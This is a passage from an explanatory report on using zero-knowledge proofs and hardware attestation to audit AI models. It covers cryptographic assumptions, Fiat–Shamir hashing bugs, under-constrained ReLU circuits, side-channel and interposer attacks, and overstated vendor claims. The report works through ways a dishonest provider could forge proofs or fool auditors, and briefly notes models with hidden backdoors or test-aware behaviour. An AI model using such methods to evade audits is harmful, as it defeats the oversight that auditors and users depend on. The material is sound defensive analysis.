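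A trusted setup also carries a long-term risk. It permanently publishes elliptic-curve points that hide τ, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could recover τ from them, even if every participant had destroyed their secret. No comparable attack on hash-based systems is known.

The main drawback of avoiding a trusted setup is larger proofs that take more work to check. A KZG opening is a single elliptic-curve point, however large the polynomial is. By Wang and colleagues' formula, a FRI opening grows with the square of the logarithm of the polynomial's degree, so raising the degree from about a million to about a trillion makes the opening about four times as large. STARK proofs are commonly tens or hundreds of kilobytes, compared with 128 bytes for Groth16. Wang and colleagues also say that systems with circuit-specific setups have the fastest proving, though this varies by design,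 since hash-based provers avoid a lot of slow elliptic-curve arithmetic.

Small proofs matter most on blockchains, where users pay for each byte they store and each step of checking. An auditor with an ordinary computer needs them much less. FlashProve's proof for one request is already 18.78 megabytes, so a few hundred extra kilobytes would make little difference. For most audits of AI models, a transparent system seems worth the larger proofs.

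Some products combine the two approaches. RISC Zero, whose software proves that ordinary programs ran correctly, first makes a hash-based proof and then wraps it in a smaller Groth16 proof. Its Groth16 ceremony had 238 contributions. The wrapper's circuit checks the first proof and is the same for every program, so the company doesn't need a new ceremony for each model. But a customer who checks only the wrapped proof still relies on that ceremony. An auditor can avoid this by asking for the original, larger proof.

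## What else must hold for a false proof to be infeasible?

Even after a sound setup, forging a proof is infeasible only if the mathematical problems behind the proof system are hard to solve and the prover cannot steer the verifier's challenges. The circuit must also describe the model exactly, and the verifier's code must make every necessary check. Most known failures have come from mistakes in design or code, but in December 2026 the mathematics also became a concern.

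### Hard problems

Groth16 and systems that use KZG commitments are secure only if nobody can work out the number hidden in an elliptic-curve point. Anyone who could do this could recover the secret from any past setup.

Hash-based systems rely on a different assumption, that it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash. A provider that could find them might open one commitment to both 3 and 5, and so prove different answers to different customers.

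Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. Cryptographers believe both are hard because many people have tried and failed to solve them, so a successful attack would matter a great deal.

On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. These weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so they were there from the start. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods, so the effect on proofs about models is unknown. Both companies see no immediate threat to the public. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that US officials had given the same assessment three days earlier. However, researchers expect the attacks to improve.

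The announcement exempts the post-quantum standards published by NIST, one of which is a signature scheme that relies only on ordinary hash functions. This is some reassurance about hash-based proofs. FlashProve is hash-based, and Razzaq reports that Anthropic considers it secure against quantum computers. But many hash-based systems use newer functions, such as Poseidon, that need fewer equations inside a circuit. The NIST standards don't use these functions, so the exemption is no evidence that the functions are safe.

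That reassurance doesn't extend to elliptic-curve proofs, though the weaknesses may have nothing to do with elliptic curves or may affect only curves that proof systems don't use. Even without these weaknesses, a developer choosing a system today would have a reason to prefer a hash-based one, because a large quantum computer would break elliptic-curve proofs.

If someone breaks a proof system, a proof that an auditor received and dated before the break is still good evidence, unless the prover already knew the attack. This exception is a problem for proofs about AI models, because the developer making the proof may also have an unreleased model that can find the attack.

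Otto concludes that being ready to change algorithms matters more than faith in any one of them. To change algorithms for a model, the developer commits to its weights under a new system. The developer should also prove that the old and new commitments are to the same weights, and has to do so while the old one is still binding.

### How many checks are enough?

The security of a hash-based proof also depends on how many random positions the verifier checks in the FRI test. To save work, the prover first combines several lists of polynomial values into one, for example by multiplying the second list by a random number and adding the result to the first.

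Results called proximity gaps limit the risk that a cheat could hide a bad list by combining it with others. They show that if one of the lists is far from every valid polynomial, the combined list will be too, for almost every k. The number of checks the verifier needs depends on how far a list must be from the valid ones.

Suppose the list is four times as long as the number of coefficients in the polynomial. The standard proved results then let a designer assume that a cheat survives each check with a probability of about 1/2. Many designers relied on an unproved conjecture that lowers this to about 1/4. Since

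(1/4)⁶⁴ = (1/2)¹²⁸ = 2⁻¹²⁸

the conjecture allows 64 checks where the proved results require 128. A system that makes only 64 checks could advertise 128 bits of security, but the proved results would support only about 64. An attack of 2⁶⁴ steps is within reach of a large data center.

In November 2025, Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart's *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* disproved the strongest forms of the conjecture. Its counterexamples concern lists very close to the conjectured limit, and it proposes slightly weaker versions as replacements. The result reduces the security margin that designers can claim, but it doesn't show how to forge proofs. Designers can restore the margin by adding checks, which makes the proofs larger. An auditor should ask whether a quoted security level is proved or depends on a conjecture.

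### Values missing from the hash

The Fiat–Shamir transform works only if the hash that replaces the random challenge includes every value the prover can choose that affects the check. Otherwise the prover can learn the challenge first, then choose the missing value so that the check passes.

In the earlier example, a provider with the weight 3 answered the questions 4, 5 and 7 with 12, 15 and 21. The verifier compared 12k + 15k² + 21k³ with 3·(4k + 5k² + 7k³). Suppose k is now a hash, but the programmer has included only the first two answers in it. The provider wants to pass off 20 as the answer to 4, so it hashes 20 and 15 and gets, say, k = 2. The right side is then 252, and the first two answers contribute 20·2 + 15·4 = 100 to the left side. The provider needs another 152, which is 8 times 19, so it gives 19 as its third answer:

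20·2 + 15·4 + 19·8 = 252

The proof passes with two false answers. If the hash had included the third answer, changing it from 21 to 19 would have produced a new k, and the provider would have had to start again.

The security firm OtterSec found this mistake in six systems (*Unfaithful Claims*, 2026). Most are zkVMs, virtual machines that prove that an ordinary program ran correctly. A developer could use a zkVM to run a scoring program on its model and prove the score. If the zkVM had a flaw like this, the developer might be able to prove a score that the program never produced.

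| System | Missing from the hash | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed sums in the proof | September 2025 | October 3, 2025 |
| Nexus | Totals used to check table lookups | October 2025 | October 24, 2025 |
| Cairo-M | Public data, including the program's output | October 2025 | October 31, 2025 |
| Ceno | Combined values for reads, writes and lookups | November 2025 | March 5, 2026 |
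| Expander | Public inputs | November 2025 | January 21, 2026 |
| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | December 2025 | December 29, 2025 |

The attack on Jolt closely resembles the toy example. A Jolt proof contains several claimed sums, and the verifier multiplies each by a challenge, adds the results and checks the total. An attacker could compute the challenges first, then solve a few linear equations to find false sums that gave the right total. Attacking Ceno required solving a quadratic equation, and attacking Cairo-M required solving a harder system of equations. OtterSec asked readers to use the flaws in Jolt and Nexus to "prove" the false claim that Fermat's Last Theorem has a counterexample.

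Each fix took only one or two lines of code. OtterSec gives several reasons why so many teams made the same mistake. Academic papers usually describe a live verifier who sends random challenges, and leave programmers to work out what to hash. In a system with many modules, the programmer of one module may assume that another handles the hashing. Hashing takes time, so teams want to hash only what seems necessary. Ordinary tests don't reveal the mistake because they use an honest prover, whose proofs are valid either way.

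Some libraries now add each value to the hash automatically when the prover sends it. This doesn't cover public inputs that the verifier gets separately, and Binius64, which used such a design, left them out of the hash. An auditor could ask for a list of every value in the verifier's equations and when each enters the hash.

### Circuits that compute their own challenge

Hashing everything in the right order still leaves a theoretical gap. The usual security argument for Fiat–Shamir treats the hash as a random function, but a real hash is a fixed program that a circuit can also run. In *How to Prove False Statements* (2025), Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov use this fact to forge proofs in a standard type of system based on GKR, a protocol that checks a circuit layer by layer.

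Suppose a circuit is meant to output two zeros. The verifier tests its outputs, a and b, by checking whether a + b·k = 0 for a challenge k. An attacker designs the circuit to compute k and then output a = −k and b = 1. Then a + b·k = −k + 1·k = 0, so the verifier accepts, although the outputs are not both zero.

The attack works only under narrow conditions: the proof system must be of this type, the circuit must be able to compute the hash that sets the challenges, and the attacker must be able to influence the circuit's design. A neural network's layers don't compute hashes, but a circuit that checks the weights against a hash commitment does, so a hash in the circuit isn't a sign of cheating.

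Testing the circuit on examples wouldn't expose the attack. Khovratovich and colleagues show how to replace any circuit with one that gives the same outputs but allows a forged proof. The auditor should therefore generate the circuit from the model's architecture with a trusted tool, instead of accepting one from the developer. Designers can also choose a challenge hash that is too complex for the circuit to compute.

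### A ReLU circuit with a missing condition

A circuit is under-constrained if it leaves out a condition and so accepts a wrong witness. Suppose a programmer writes a circuit for a ReLU unit, which turns negative inputs into zero. For each input x, the prover supplies the output y and a number b, which should be 1 if x is at least zero and 0 if x is negative. The circuit needs these conditions:

- b is 0 or 1
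- b matches the sign of x
- b·(y − x) = 0
- (1 − b)·y = 0

The condition b·(y − x) = 0 forces y to equal x when b is 1, and (1 − b)·y = 0 forces y to be zero when b is 0. If the programmer forgets the second condition, the circuit still works for positive inputs but accepts any output for a negative one.

Suppose a bank's model computes 2·ReLU(income − 20) and approves a loan if the result is at least 10. For an applicant with an income of 12, x = income − 20 is −8, so y = ReLU(x) should be 0 and the bank should refuse the loan. The faulty circuit lets the bank enter y = 5, get a result of 10, and prove that its committed model approved the loan. The weights are unchanged and the cryptography works, but the proof is about a different function from the one the model computes.

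An honest prover always enters y = 0 here, so ordinary tests would pass. In a network with millions of ReLU units, a cheating prover could choose the output of every unit with a negative input, and so could probably produce almost any answer. Forgetting to limit the remainder in the earlier rounding example is the same kind of mistake.

To find such mistakes, a reviewer can look for two different outputs that the circuit accepts for the same input. For arithmetic modulo 97, a computer could try every possible y. Real systems use primes too large for this search, so reviewers need a mathematical argument that only one output is possible.

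### Mistakes in the verifier

Even with a correct circuit, the verifier can accept a false claim if its code leaves out a check. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 97. Then 4 and 101 are the same number, so a proof about the input 4 is also a proof about 101. If the code doesn't reject inputs above 96, a provider could use one proof for two different requests.

The verifier must also use the right circuit and parameters, which the verifiers of Veil Cash and FoomCash did not.

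Mistakes in the prover's code are less dangerous for soundness, because a sound verifier rejects false claims however the prover made the proof. A faulty prover may crash, produce invalid proofs or leak secrets. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's prover has not been formally verified, while its developers put considerable effort into verifying the verifier.

### What the SP1 proofs assume

Formal verification can rule out many of these mistakes, including ones that only a dishonest prover would exploit. But it guarantees only what the theorem states, and only if the theorem's assumptions hold. SP1 Hypercube, a zkVM made by Succinct, shows how much can go wrong there.

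In October 2025, Succinct announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had used Lean to verify the circuits for 62 of the machine's instructions. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), written for the Ethereum Foundation, reports only 51 complete and correct proofs. These covered 40 of the 41 arithmetic and logic instructions, 7 of the 10 that control the order of execution, and 4 of the 11 that use memory.

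One theorem contained contradictory assumptions because a copying mistake required the same number to be both 0 and 1. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted a proof that established nothing about the circuit. The circuit turned out to be correct.

Four other theorems compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the specification for loading one byte, so finishing their proofs would not have shown that those instructions were correct. The proofs of all six theorems about load instructions still contained gaps, and three other instructions had no theorem.

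The remaining case was a real bug in SP1's handling of JALR, an instruction that jumps to a computed address. JALR should first round an odd address down to an even one, but SP1 left out this step. The Lean theorem did not cover odd addresses because it assumed the address was already a multiple of four. A standard test found the bug, and Succinct fixed it in its next release. The bug prevented honest users from proving some valid programs but did not help anyone prove a false claim.

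Each of the 51 correct theorems covers only one step of one instruction. To conclude that a whole program ran correctly, a verifier must also assume that the machine's memory is consistent and that the links between its circuits work. The theorems apply only when an optional memory-protection feature is off. When it is on, the circuits no longer force each instruction to match the loaded program. A developer that used SP1 to prove a test score would therefore need to show that the feature was off, or find other evidence that the scoring program was the one that ran.

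Another set of Lean proofs for SP1, listed on Reservoir, closes some of these gaps. They cover the exact equations that SP1's code produces, and the soundness proofs are complete. Several proofs that SP1 accepts every valid step are unfinished, but any error they would have caught could only make SP1 reject a valid step.

### FlashProve's Lean proofs

Constantin reports that Anthropic used Lean for FlashProve's main security guarantees partly because Claude, whose choices can be hard to audit, had helped build the system. Lean can check a proof no matter who wrote it, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted.

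Rahul Dalal, one of FlashProve's developers, had seen this problem in an earlier project. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Claude to check 30 pages of new arguments about VEIL, a method for adding zero knowledge to hash-based proofs. The work showed that one protocol satisfied a slightly weaker form of zero knowledge than claimed. But Claude also made mistakes in the definitions. It described cheating provers that had less information than real ones would, so a theorem about them could miss a real attack. It also confused statements like "every lock has a key" with ones like "one key opens every lock". Dalal recommends that people write the definitions by hand and leave only the proofs to the AI.

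FlashProve's paper, Lean protocol and running code may differ. The Lean theorem covers only the slow Lean verifier. The evidence for the fast C++ verifier is that it agrees with the Lean verifier on test proofs. This evidence is weaker than a theorem because a forged proof could exploit a case the tests missed. For an important claim, an auditor could run the slow Lean verifier instead.

The auditor would still rely on Lean itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents have recently found bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command can recheck a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of these kernels and proved it consistent under human supervision. Another is a translation of that kernel into a different programming language, so a bug in one compiler is unlikely to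 affect both.

Recent work suggests AI could also help extend proofs about a formal protocol to the running code. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved security properties of the Signal messaging protocol for the unmodified machine code of its main implementation. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which Lean checked. A similar proof for FlashProve's C++ verifier would be much stronger evidence than tests. But people would still need to examine the specifications. The Signal proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves.

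## Can a zero-knowledge proof still leak secrets about the model?

A zero-knowledge proof can still leak secrets about a model, either through the machine that makes the proof or through the statement being proved. Zero knowledge covers only the messages that the prover sends, so how long the prover takes, which parts of memory it uses and how much power it draws can all depend on the secret weights.

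Generating a proof can leak information through side channels. A customer can time a proof over the network, and a program on the same processor can observe memory use. Software can sometimes measure power use without a meter. AMD describes an attack called PowerHook that makes a protected program repeat the same code until faint differences in power use reveal parts of an encryption key.

### Proof times in Zcash

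The clearest measured case comes from private cryptocurrencies. In *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions*, Tramer, Boneh and Paterson (2020) found that the time Zcash's software took to make a proof depended on the secret amount being sent. The prover added one elliptic-curve point for each 1 in the binary form of its secrets and skipped the zeros to save work. The number 8 (1000 in binary) needs one point, while 7 (0111) needs three. The time therefore gave a rough count of the ones, which was clearly correlated with the amount.

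In *Linking anonymous transactions via remote side-channel attacks*, Tramer says this leak might be hard to measure remotely unless someone pays at regular intervals or has a remote service make the proofs. A model provider's customer is better placed to measure it, because she chooses when to ask and sees when the proof arrives.

Another attack did work over the internet. Zcash's software tried to decrypt every incoming transaction, and only the payee's copy succeeded. That copy then ran an extra check before answering any other message. The researchers sent a transaction followed by a ping, a routine message that prompts a reply, and timed the reply. From London, they could detect the extra delay of about 1.5 milliseconds on a computer in Zurich. The delay identified the payee's computer, even though the cryptography was intact.

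Zcash responded by separating the software that handles network messages from the wallet that holds the keys. Monero, another private cryptocurrency, already did this, but its wallet waited a fixed time after finishing its work before making the next request, so the gap between requests revealed how long the work had taken. Tramer recommends making requests at fixed clock times instead.

Random delays are a poor substitute because an attacker can repeat the measurement and average them out. If the delays have a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, the average of 900 measurements has a standard deviation of 15/√900 = 0.5 milliseconds, which is small enough to reveal a 1.5-millisecond difference. A model provider could instead release every proof at a fixed time after the request, provided even the slowest proof is ready by then.

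Both projects fixed the network attacks. To prevent leaks through proof times, Tramer recommends constant-time code, which takes the same amount of time whatever the secret is. Penumbra, another private cryptocurrency network, had the same kind of timing leak. Zellic's *Timing side channel in Groth16 proof generation* reports that proof times for zero and nonzero amounts differed by about 6 milliseconds, out of roughly 340.

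### Cache attacks on model provers

Programs that run on the same processor share a small, fast memory called a cache. A spy program can fill part of it with its own data, wait briefly, and time how long the data takes to read back. A slow read means another program has pushed the data out. This reveals which parts of the cache the other program used, but not the data it stored there.

In *ZKCache*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this method against EZKL and a similar system, TeleSparse. The attacking program needed no special privileges, but it had to run on the same processor as the prover.

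The tested networks recognize images by sliding small filters across them. In the paper's example, a layer has 64 filters, each covering 3×3 pixels in three colors. A filter multiplies 27 pairs of numbers at each of 224×224 positions, and the prover repeats this sweep for each of the 64 filters. Larger filters make each step longer, and more filters add sweeps. EZKL also runs through the model twice for each proof, which gives the spy two chances to observe the pattern.

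The team first recorded 60 proofs for each of many layer types and trained a neural network to recognize them. The team then ruled out combinations in which one layer's output would not fit the next layer's input. From a single proof, they identified 98.6% of the operations and 93.2% of their settings, such as filter size. For ResNet-18, which has shortcuts between layers, they recovered the exact connections in 50 of 60 trials.

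These results may overstate the danger to an unusual architecture. ResNet-18 and the other network, VGG16, are well-known designs, and the team had already recorded over 90% of the two networks' layer configurations from other models. The attack also doesn't recover weights.

Developers can reduce the leak by making different layers do the same amount of computation. For example, if a layer with 50 filters does as much computation as one with 64, the spy can't tell them apart. In a test of this defense on TeleSparse, the share of settings recovered fell from 92.7% to 24.6%, but the defense required 53% more computation.

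Secret numbers can leak through the cache too. Suppose a prover works modulo 97 and adds 90 to a secret number. If the sum is 97 or more, the prover runs extra code to subtract 97. A spy who detects that code through the cache learns that the secret is at least 7. If the prover adds 2 instead, a spy who detects the code learns that the secret is 95 or 96.

Mukherjee, Rechberger and Schofnegger (2024), in *Cache Timing Leakages in Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, found cache timing leaks in software for the hash function Poseidon. In one version, a typical constant revealed one bit of a 31-bit input, while an extreme constant could reveal nine. The random numbers a system adds for zero knowledge don't prevent this, because the machine has to process them too. For some demonstrations, the team inserted filler instructions to make the code easier to observe, so real attacks may be harder. Constant-time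 versions of the software were not necessarily much slower.

### What to test in large provers

Nobody appears to have published side-channel measurements for a GPU prover of a large language model. Deng and colleagues did not test GPUs, and their attack would reveal little about FlashProve because FlashProve doesn't hide the model's architecture. The secrets worth testing for leaks are the weights and any hidden system prompt.

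Tests for leaks could include work that depends on which experts a model activates. FlashProve proves only the experts that ran, so a 20-token request to Llama 4 Maverick involves at most 20 of the 128 experts in any layer. If the prover loaded only those experts onto the GPU, someone who could observe the transfers might learn something about the text. With 1,024 tokens spread evenly, almost every expert would run, so the observer would have to estimate how many tokens each one received, about eight on average. Proving requests in batches would obscure the pattern further.

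If a prover skipped zero weights, its proving time could leak how many weights are zero, just as Zcash's proving time leaked information about transaction amounts. Proving time could also reveal the length of a hidden system prompt, unless the provider padded all requests to the same length.

### What true statements reveal

Even if the proof system leaks nothing, the statement it proves can reveal a secret. *Cheesecloth* (2023) describes a system for proving that a program has a security flaw without revealing the flaw, but the public statement includes a limit on how many steps the program took. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025), which covers proofs about logical formulas, reports a similar leak of size limits and suggests hiding the true sizes with padding, which requires extra computation. A circuit for a neural network can likewise reveal the number and size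 of the network's layers.

Many proved answers together can reveal much more. Suppose a bank approves loans above a secret income cutoff, which is one of 1,024 possible values. Someone who can submit test applications can halve the remaining range with each one and find the cutoff after ten. The answers reveal the cutoff even though every proof is perfectly zero-knowledge. The proofs even help the attacker, because they prevent the bank from hiding the cutoff by occasionally giving a false answer.

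Large models require far more questions, but they are still at risk. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that attackers can extract weights and training data from deployed models.

A single test score reveals little. A test with 10,000 questions has only 10,001 possible scores, so one score carries at most about 13 bits of information. But suppose a developer proves that its model got 9,412 questions right, and then proves that it got 9,413 right on the same questions plus one more. Anyone can now tell that the model answered the extra question correctly. To limit such leaks, the developer can restrict the number of audits or prove only that the score passed a threshold.

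### Plain hashes of guessable weights

A plain hash doesn't hide a weight that someone can guess. If a provider hashed each 4-bit weight separately, an attacker could hash all 16 possible values and look up every weight in the model. Hashing five weights at a time would barely help, because there are only 16⁵ (about a million) possible combinations.

A single hash of a whole model is safer than a hash of a short secret, because nobody could guess 400 billion weights at once. But a competitor who suspected that a secret model was an exact copy of an open one could hash the open model and compare. Now suppose a grant agency publishes a hash of its scoring rubric, and applicants know everything in the rubric except the percentages for five criteria. If each percentage is a positive multiple of 5 and they add up to 100, an applicant could find the percentages by hashing at most 3,876 possible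 rubrics and looking for a match.

The random number r in a commitment prevents an attacker from checking guesses about the weights. With a 256-bit r, someone who guesses that a weight is 3 would have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ values of r to check the guess. A provider that hashes weights in separate blocks needs a fresh r for each block. If it reused one, equal blocks would have equal hashes, and an attacker could guess the most common weights from how often each hash appeared.

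### When a leak allows forgery

A side channel usually threatens secrecy but not soundness, because soundness must hold even against a provider that knows all its own secrets. In the toy example, a thief who learned the weight 3 and its random number could prove that 4 gives 12 but not that it gives 20, so customers could still trust the proofs.

The exceptions are secrets that the prover must not know. One is the secret number from a trusted setup, which lets its holder forge proofs. Another is someone else's signing key. If a hospital's key leaked, a drug company could sign invented records and correctly prove that every record had a valid signature. Hardware attestation also depends entirely on such a key.

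### Physical attacks on attested processors

Some systems use attestation instead of a proof. Bicakci's design for grant agencies runs the scoring model in a protected part of a processor, which signs a record linking the application, the model, the rubric and the result. Bicakci chose attestation because proofs for large language models took too much computation for routine use.

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on such processors. Each uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

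| Attack | Memory type | Cost of device | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Redirects memory access to read and change protected data |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | Records encrypted data |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records encrypted data |

The cost figures come from Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), SecurityWeek and KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM. All three attacks require physical access to the server. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel and takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

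TEE.fail exploits the same weakness as a plain hash. These processors encrypt memory without fresh randomness, so writing the same data to the same place always gives the same encrypted result. An attacker can build a dictionary of these results and use it to recognize secret values, including the one-time number k that a chip uses when it signs a report. In a common signature scheme, k is related to the secret key d by

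s·k = h + r·d

where s, h and r are public. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 97, with s = 45, h = 10 and r = 3. An attacker who learns that k = 5 can compute 45·5 = 225, which is 31 modulo 97. Then 3d = 21, so the key is 7. With the real key, the attacker can sign a report that claims a machine is running approved software when it isn't. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also affects Nvidia's protected GPUs, because they rely on these processors.

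The chip makers do not promise protection against physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix for TEE.fail, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats the attack as out of scope. For Battering RAM, Intel (2025) recommends an extra integrity check available on newer chips and advises customers to find out how well their servers are physically protected. Nvidia acknowledged the TEE.fail findings, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

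That position is reasonable for a customer who mainly fears remote hackers, but it is little help to an auditor who suspects an AI developer of cheating, because the developer may own the servers and control their operating systems. KU Leuven warns that Battering RAM leaves no trace, so a later inspection might not reveal it. An auditor would need to know which machines signed the reports and who had access to those machines.

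Restricting physical access to servers doesn't always protect them. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, a 2026 attack that lets a malicious cloud host forge attestation reports on AMD servers using only software. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) describes another attack, in which a host infers secrets from a protected program's memory use. Intel says the program's developers can prevent this by following its advice on side channels.

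A provider can also use attestation alongside a proof, for example by running the prover inside a protected processor so that the cloud host can't read the weights. If the host breaks that protection, it may steal the weights, but it still can't produce a valid proof for a false reply.

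## Which claims about verifiable AI go further than the proofs?

Claims about verifiable AI go further than the proofs when they treat a fact about one computation as a fact about an answer, a model or a whole company. Most of these claims start from something true. For example, a proof can show that a model computed its reply correctly, and a company then advertises that the model's replies are correct.

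The vocabulary of verifiable AI makes it easy to claim more than the proofs establish. "Verified" means that someone checked a claim, but readers also need to know which claim. "Verifiable" means that someone could check it, even if nobody ever does. "Trustless", a common word in the blockchain business, means that users don't have to rely on the honesty of a particular party, usually whoever runs the service. They may still have to rely on the setup, the code and the data.

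### Claims and supported statements

The claims in the table come from companies, researchers and commentators. Lagrange (2025) and Inference Labs sell proofs of inference. Attestable's chief executive, Yogev Bar-On, discussed the company's launch in CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. *Attestable Audits*, the paper on testing models inside trusted hardware, is unrelated to that company. Cho writes for the security firm Kudelski, and Chainscore Labs is a blockchain consultancy. The funding site Manifund lists a project to prove limits on training compute.

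The last two rows are about hardware attestation. In *Launch HN*, Tanya, Sacha and colleagues introduced their company Tinfoil, which runs AI models privately in the cloud. *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) describes a startup that certifies where a model runs.

| Source | Claim | Strongest supported statement |
|---|---|---|
| Inference Labs, undated | "every AI result is correct" | A committed model gave this output for this input. |
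| Lagrange, September 2025 | "proving AI correctness" is now "cryptographically guaranteed" | The committed version of Gemma 3 gave this output for this input. |
| Bar-On in CTech, August 2026 | "we can make sure that we only do good" | A committed model carried out the stated calculations. |
| Cho, April 2025 | Verification extends to "data collection, filtering, and preparation" | The developer filtered, prepared and trained on the committed data as stated. |
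| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Users can verify that they are using "a compliant AI model" | The model in use earned this score on this benchmark. |
| Chainscore Labs, undated | "compliance certificate for the model" | A committed model gave this output for inputs that someone approved. |
| Manifund, undated | Compute "bounds for pretraining" | The declared run took at most this many operations. |
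| Tanya and colleagues, undated | "without you having to trust us" | A chip signed a report that it was running this software. |
| Nexithon Technologies, November 2026 | "cryptographic receipt" | A particular chip signed a report about the software it was running. |

The statements in the last column assume a sound proof system and correct code. For *Attestable Audits*, Tinfoil and Lucid, they assume trustworthy chips instead of a sound proof system.

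### From correct computation to correct answers

On its website, Lagrange complains that people have to take an institution's word that AI systems give them "the correct answers". It offers a foundation for "proving the correctness of AI outputs", but the system it describes proves only that "the output Y came from running the model on input X".

The explanation is accurate, but a proof solves only part of the problem. Lagrange also complains that people can't tell whether a service uses the right model, and a proof helps with that. It doesn't help with wrong answers, because the right model can produce them even when it is run correctly.

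Lagrange's press release reports 3 million verified inferences, and Inference Labs counts 292 million proofs. Neither number indicates how many of the answers were true.

### From a known model to a safe one

Weiss (2023), in *These researchers are terrified of A.I*, reported on people who hoped to use zero-knowledge proofs against dangerous AI. According to the headline, they thought cryptography could keep "our future robot overlords in check". The photo caption made the much weaker claim that such proofs "may help verify A.I." A proof of inference could show which model produced an output, but it would not stop the model from producing it.

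Cho warns that a badly trained model can pass its tests while hiding a backdoor, and offers proofs of correct training as a solution. Such proofs would not stop a developer from planting a backdoor by following the agreed procedure with poisoned data or tampered starting weights, though Cho later lists data poisoning among several attacks that could compromise these systems.

The claim about "data collection, filtering, and preparation" is partly right. Filtering and preparation are computations, so a proof can cover them. Collection happens in hospitals, on websites and in other places outside the proof. For example, a developer can prove that it removed every record with a missing age, but not that the remaining ages are correct.

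Polyhedra's *Scaling Trust in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* opens with the question of how people can be sure that AI systems treat them fairly. It gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to diagnose cancer, and offers a proof system for large language models as the answer. The hospital could use that system to confirm that the promised model had processed a patient's scan, but it would also need test results from patients like its own to learn how often the model misses a tumor.

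### From a test score to compliance

*Attestable Audits* claims in its abstract to provide evidence that a model is "compliant", but the method it describes establishes less. Trusted hardware runs a benchmark and signs the result, and users can later confirm that they are interacting with an "audited model". That model may have failed its audit, or it may have passed while its developer broke the law in some other way. For example, no benchmark score shows whether a developer has met the AI Act's duties to report serious incidents and protect models from theft.

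Chainscore Labs describes a hedge fund that cannot prove to its regulator that a trading decision was "free from bias or unlicensed data". Chainscore proposes a proof that "a specific, audited model executed correctly on approved inputs". Such a proof would not establish that the decision was free from either problem. Someone would have to check for both beforehand, when auditing the model and approving the inputs.

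Academic proposals vary more. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) says that proofs can demonstrate "adherence to set requirements" and so promote "compliance with Trustworthy AI principles". In its example, a benefit is available to people who earn less than $30,000, and a citizen proves that her income meets this rule without revealing it.

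As described, the proof shows only that some secret number is below 30,000. A millionaire could enter 20,000 and produce a valid proof. The proof would also have to show that the number matches a record of her income signed by someone like an employer or a tax office. The example is a simplified introduction, but it leaves out the signed record that would make the proof useful to a benefits office. According to the survey, researchers have concentrated on inference and paid much less attention to training and data preparation.

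A later paper from the same group is more careful, despite its title. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents software for managing zero-knowledge audits. It describes the proofs as evidence about "well-defined computational statements", which auditors can use as one input to their legal judgment of whether a company complies.

The motivating example of Volkswagen, whose cars produced lower emissions in official tests than on the road, is less convincing. The software that recognized the tests was also the software that ran on the road, so Volkswagen could have committed to it and proved that every car used it. Using the same commitment for testing and deployment can reveal that a model was swapped, but not that it behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

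### "Trustless" systems

Scaramuzza and colleagues describe ZkAudit, the system for answering questions about a secret dataset, as a framework for "trustless verification". This is fair for the arithmetic, which nobody has to trust the developer to do correctly, but people still have to trust the developer to supply honest data.

Inference Labs wants AI to be "governed by cryptographic certainty instead of centralized authorities". Cryptography can check whether a computation followed a rule, but people still need some authority to choose the rule.

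Users of a trustless system may also depend on a setup, as the losses at Veil Cash and FoomCash showed.

The proofs also depend on the code that implements them. In spring 2026, Google researchers published a zero-knowledge proof that they had designed an unusually efficient quantum circuit. They concluded that an early quantum computer could use it to break elliptic-curve keys in as little as nine minutes. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the security firm produced a proof two weeks later of a circuit that was better on every measure. The firm did this by exploiting several bugs in Google's proving code, not through a breakthrough in quantum computing.

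Google fixed the code, and the bugs did not affect its scientific claims. But anyone who checked only the proofs would have believed the false result too. A sound verifier can't catch a mistake in the program itself, because it checks only that the program ran as written.

A proof that a model ran correctly does not show that its input data was accurate. BlockEden.xyz promotes proofs for automated lending on blockchains, where software sells a borrower's collateral if its price falls too far. The company reports that such sales caused more than $2.3 billion in losses in 2025, and attributes 40% of this, or over $900 million, to slow or manipulated price data. It offers a proof that a forecast "was computed correctly". But if an attacker supplies a false price, the software will compute the forecast correctly from that price, so the proof would not prevent the losses caused by bad price data.

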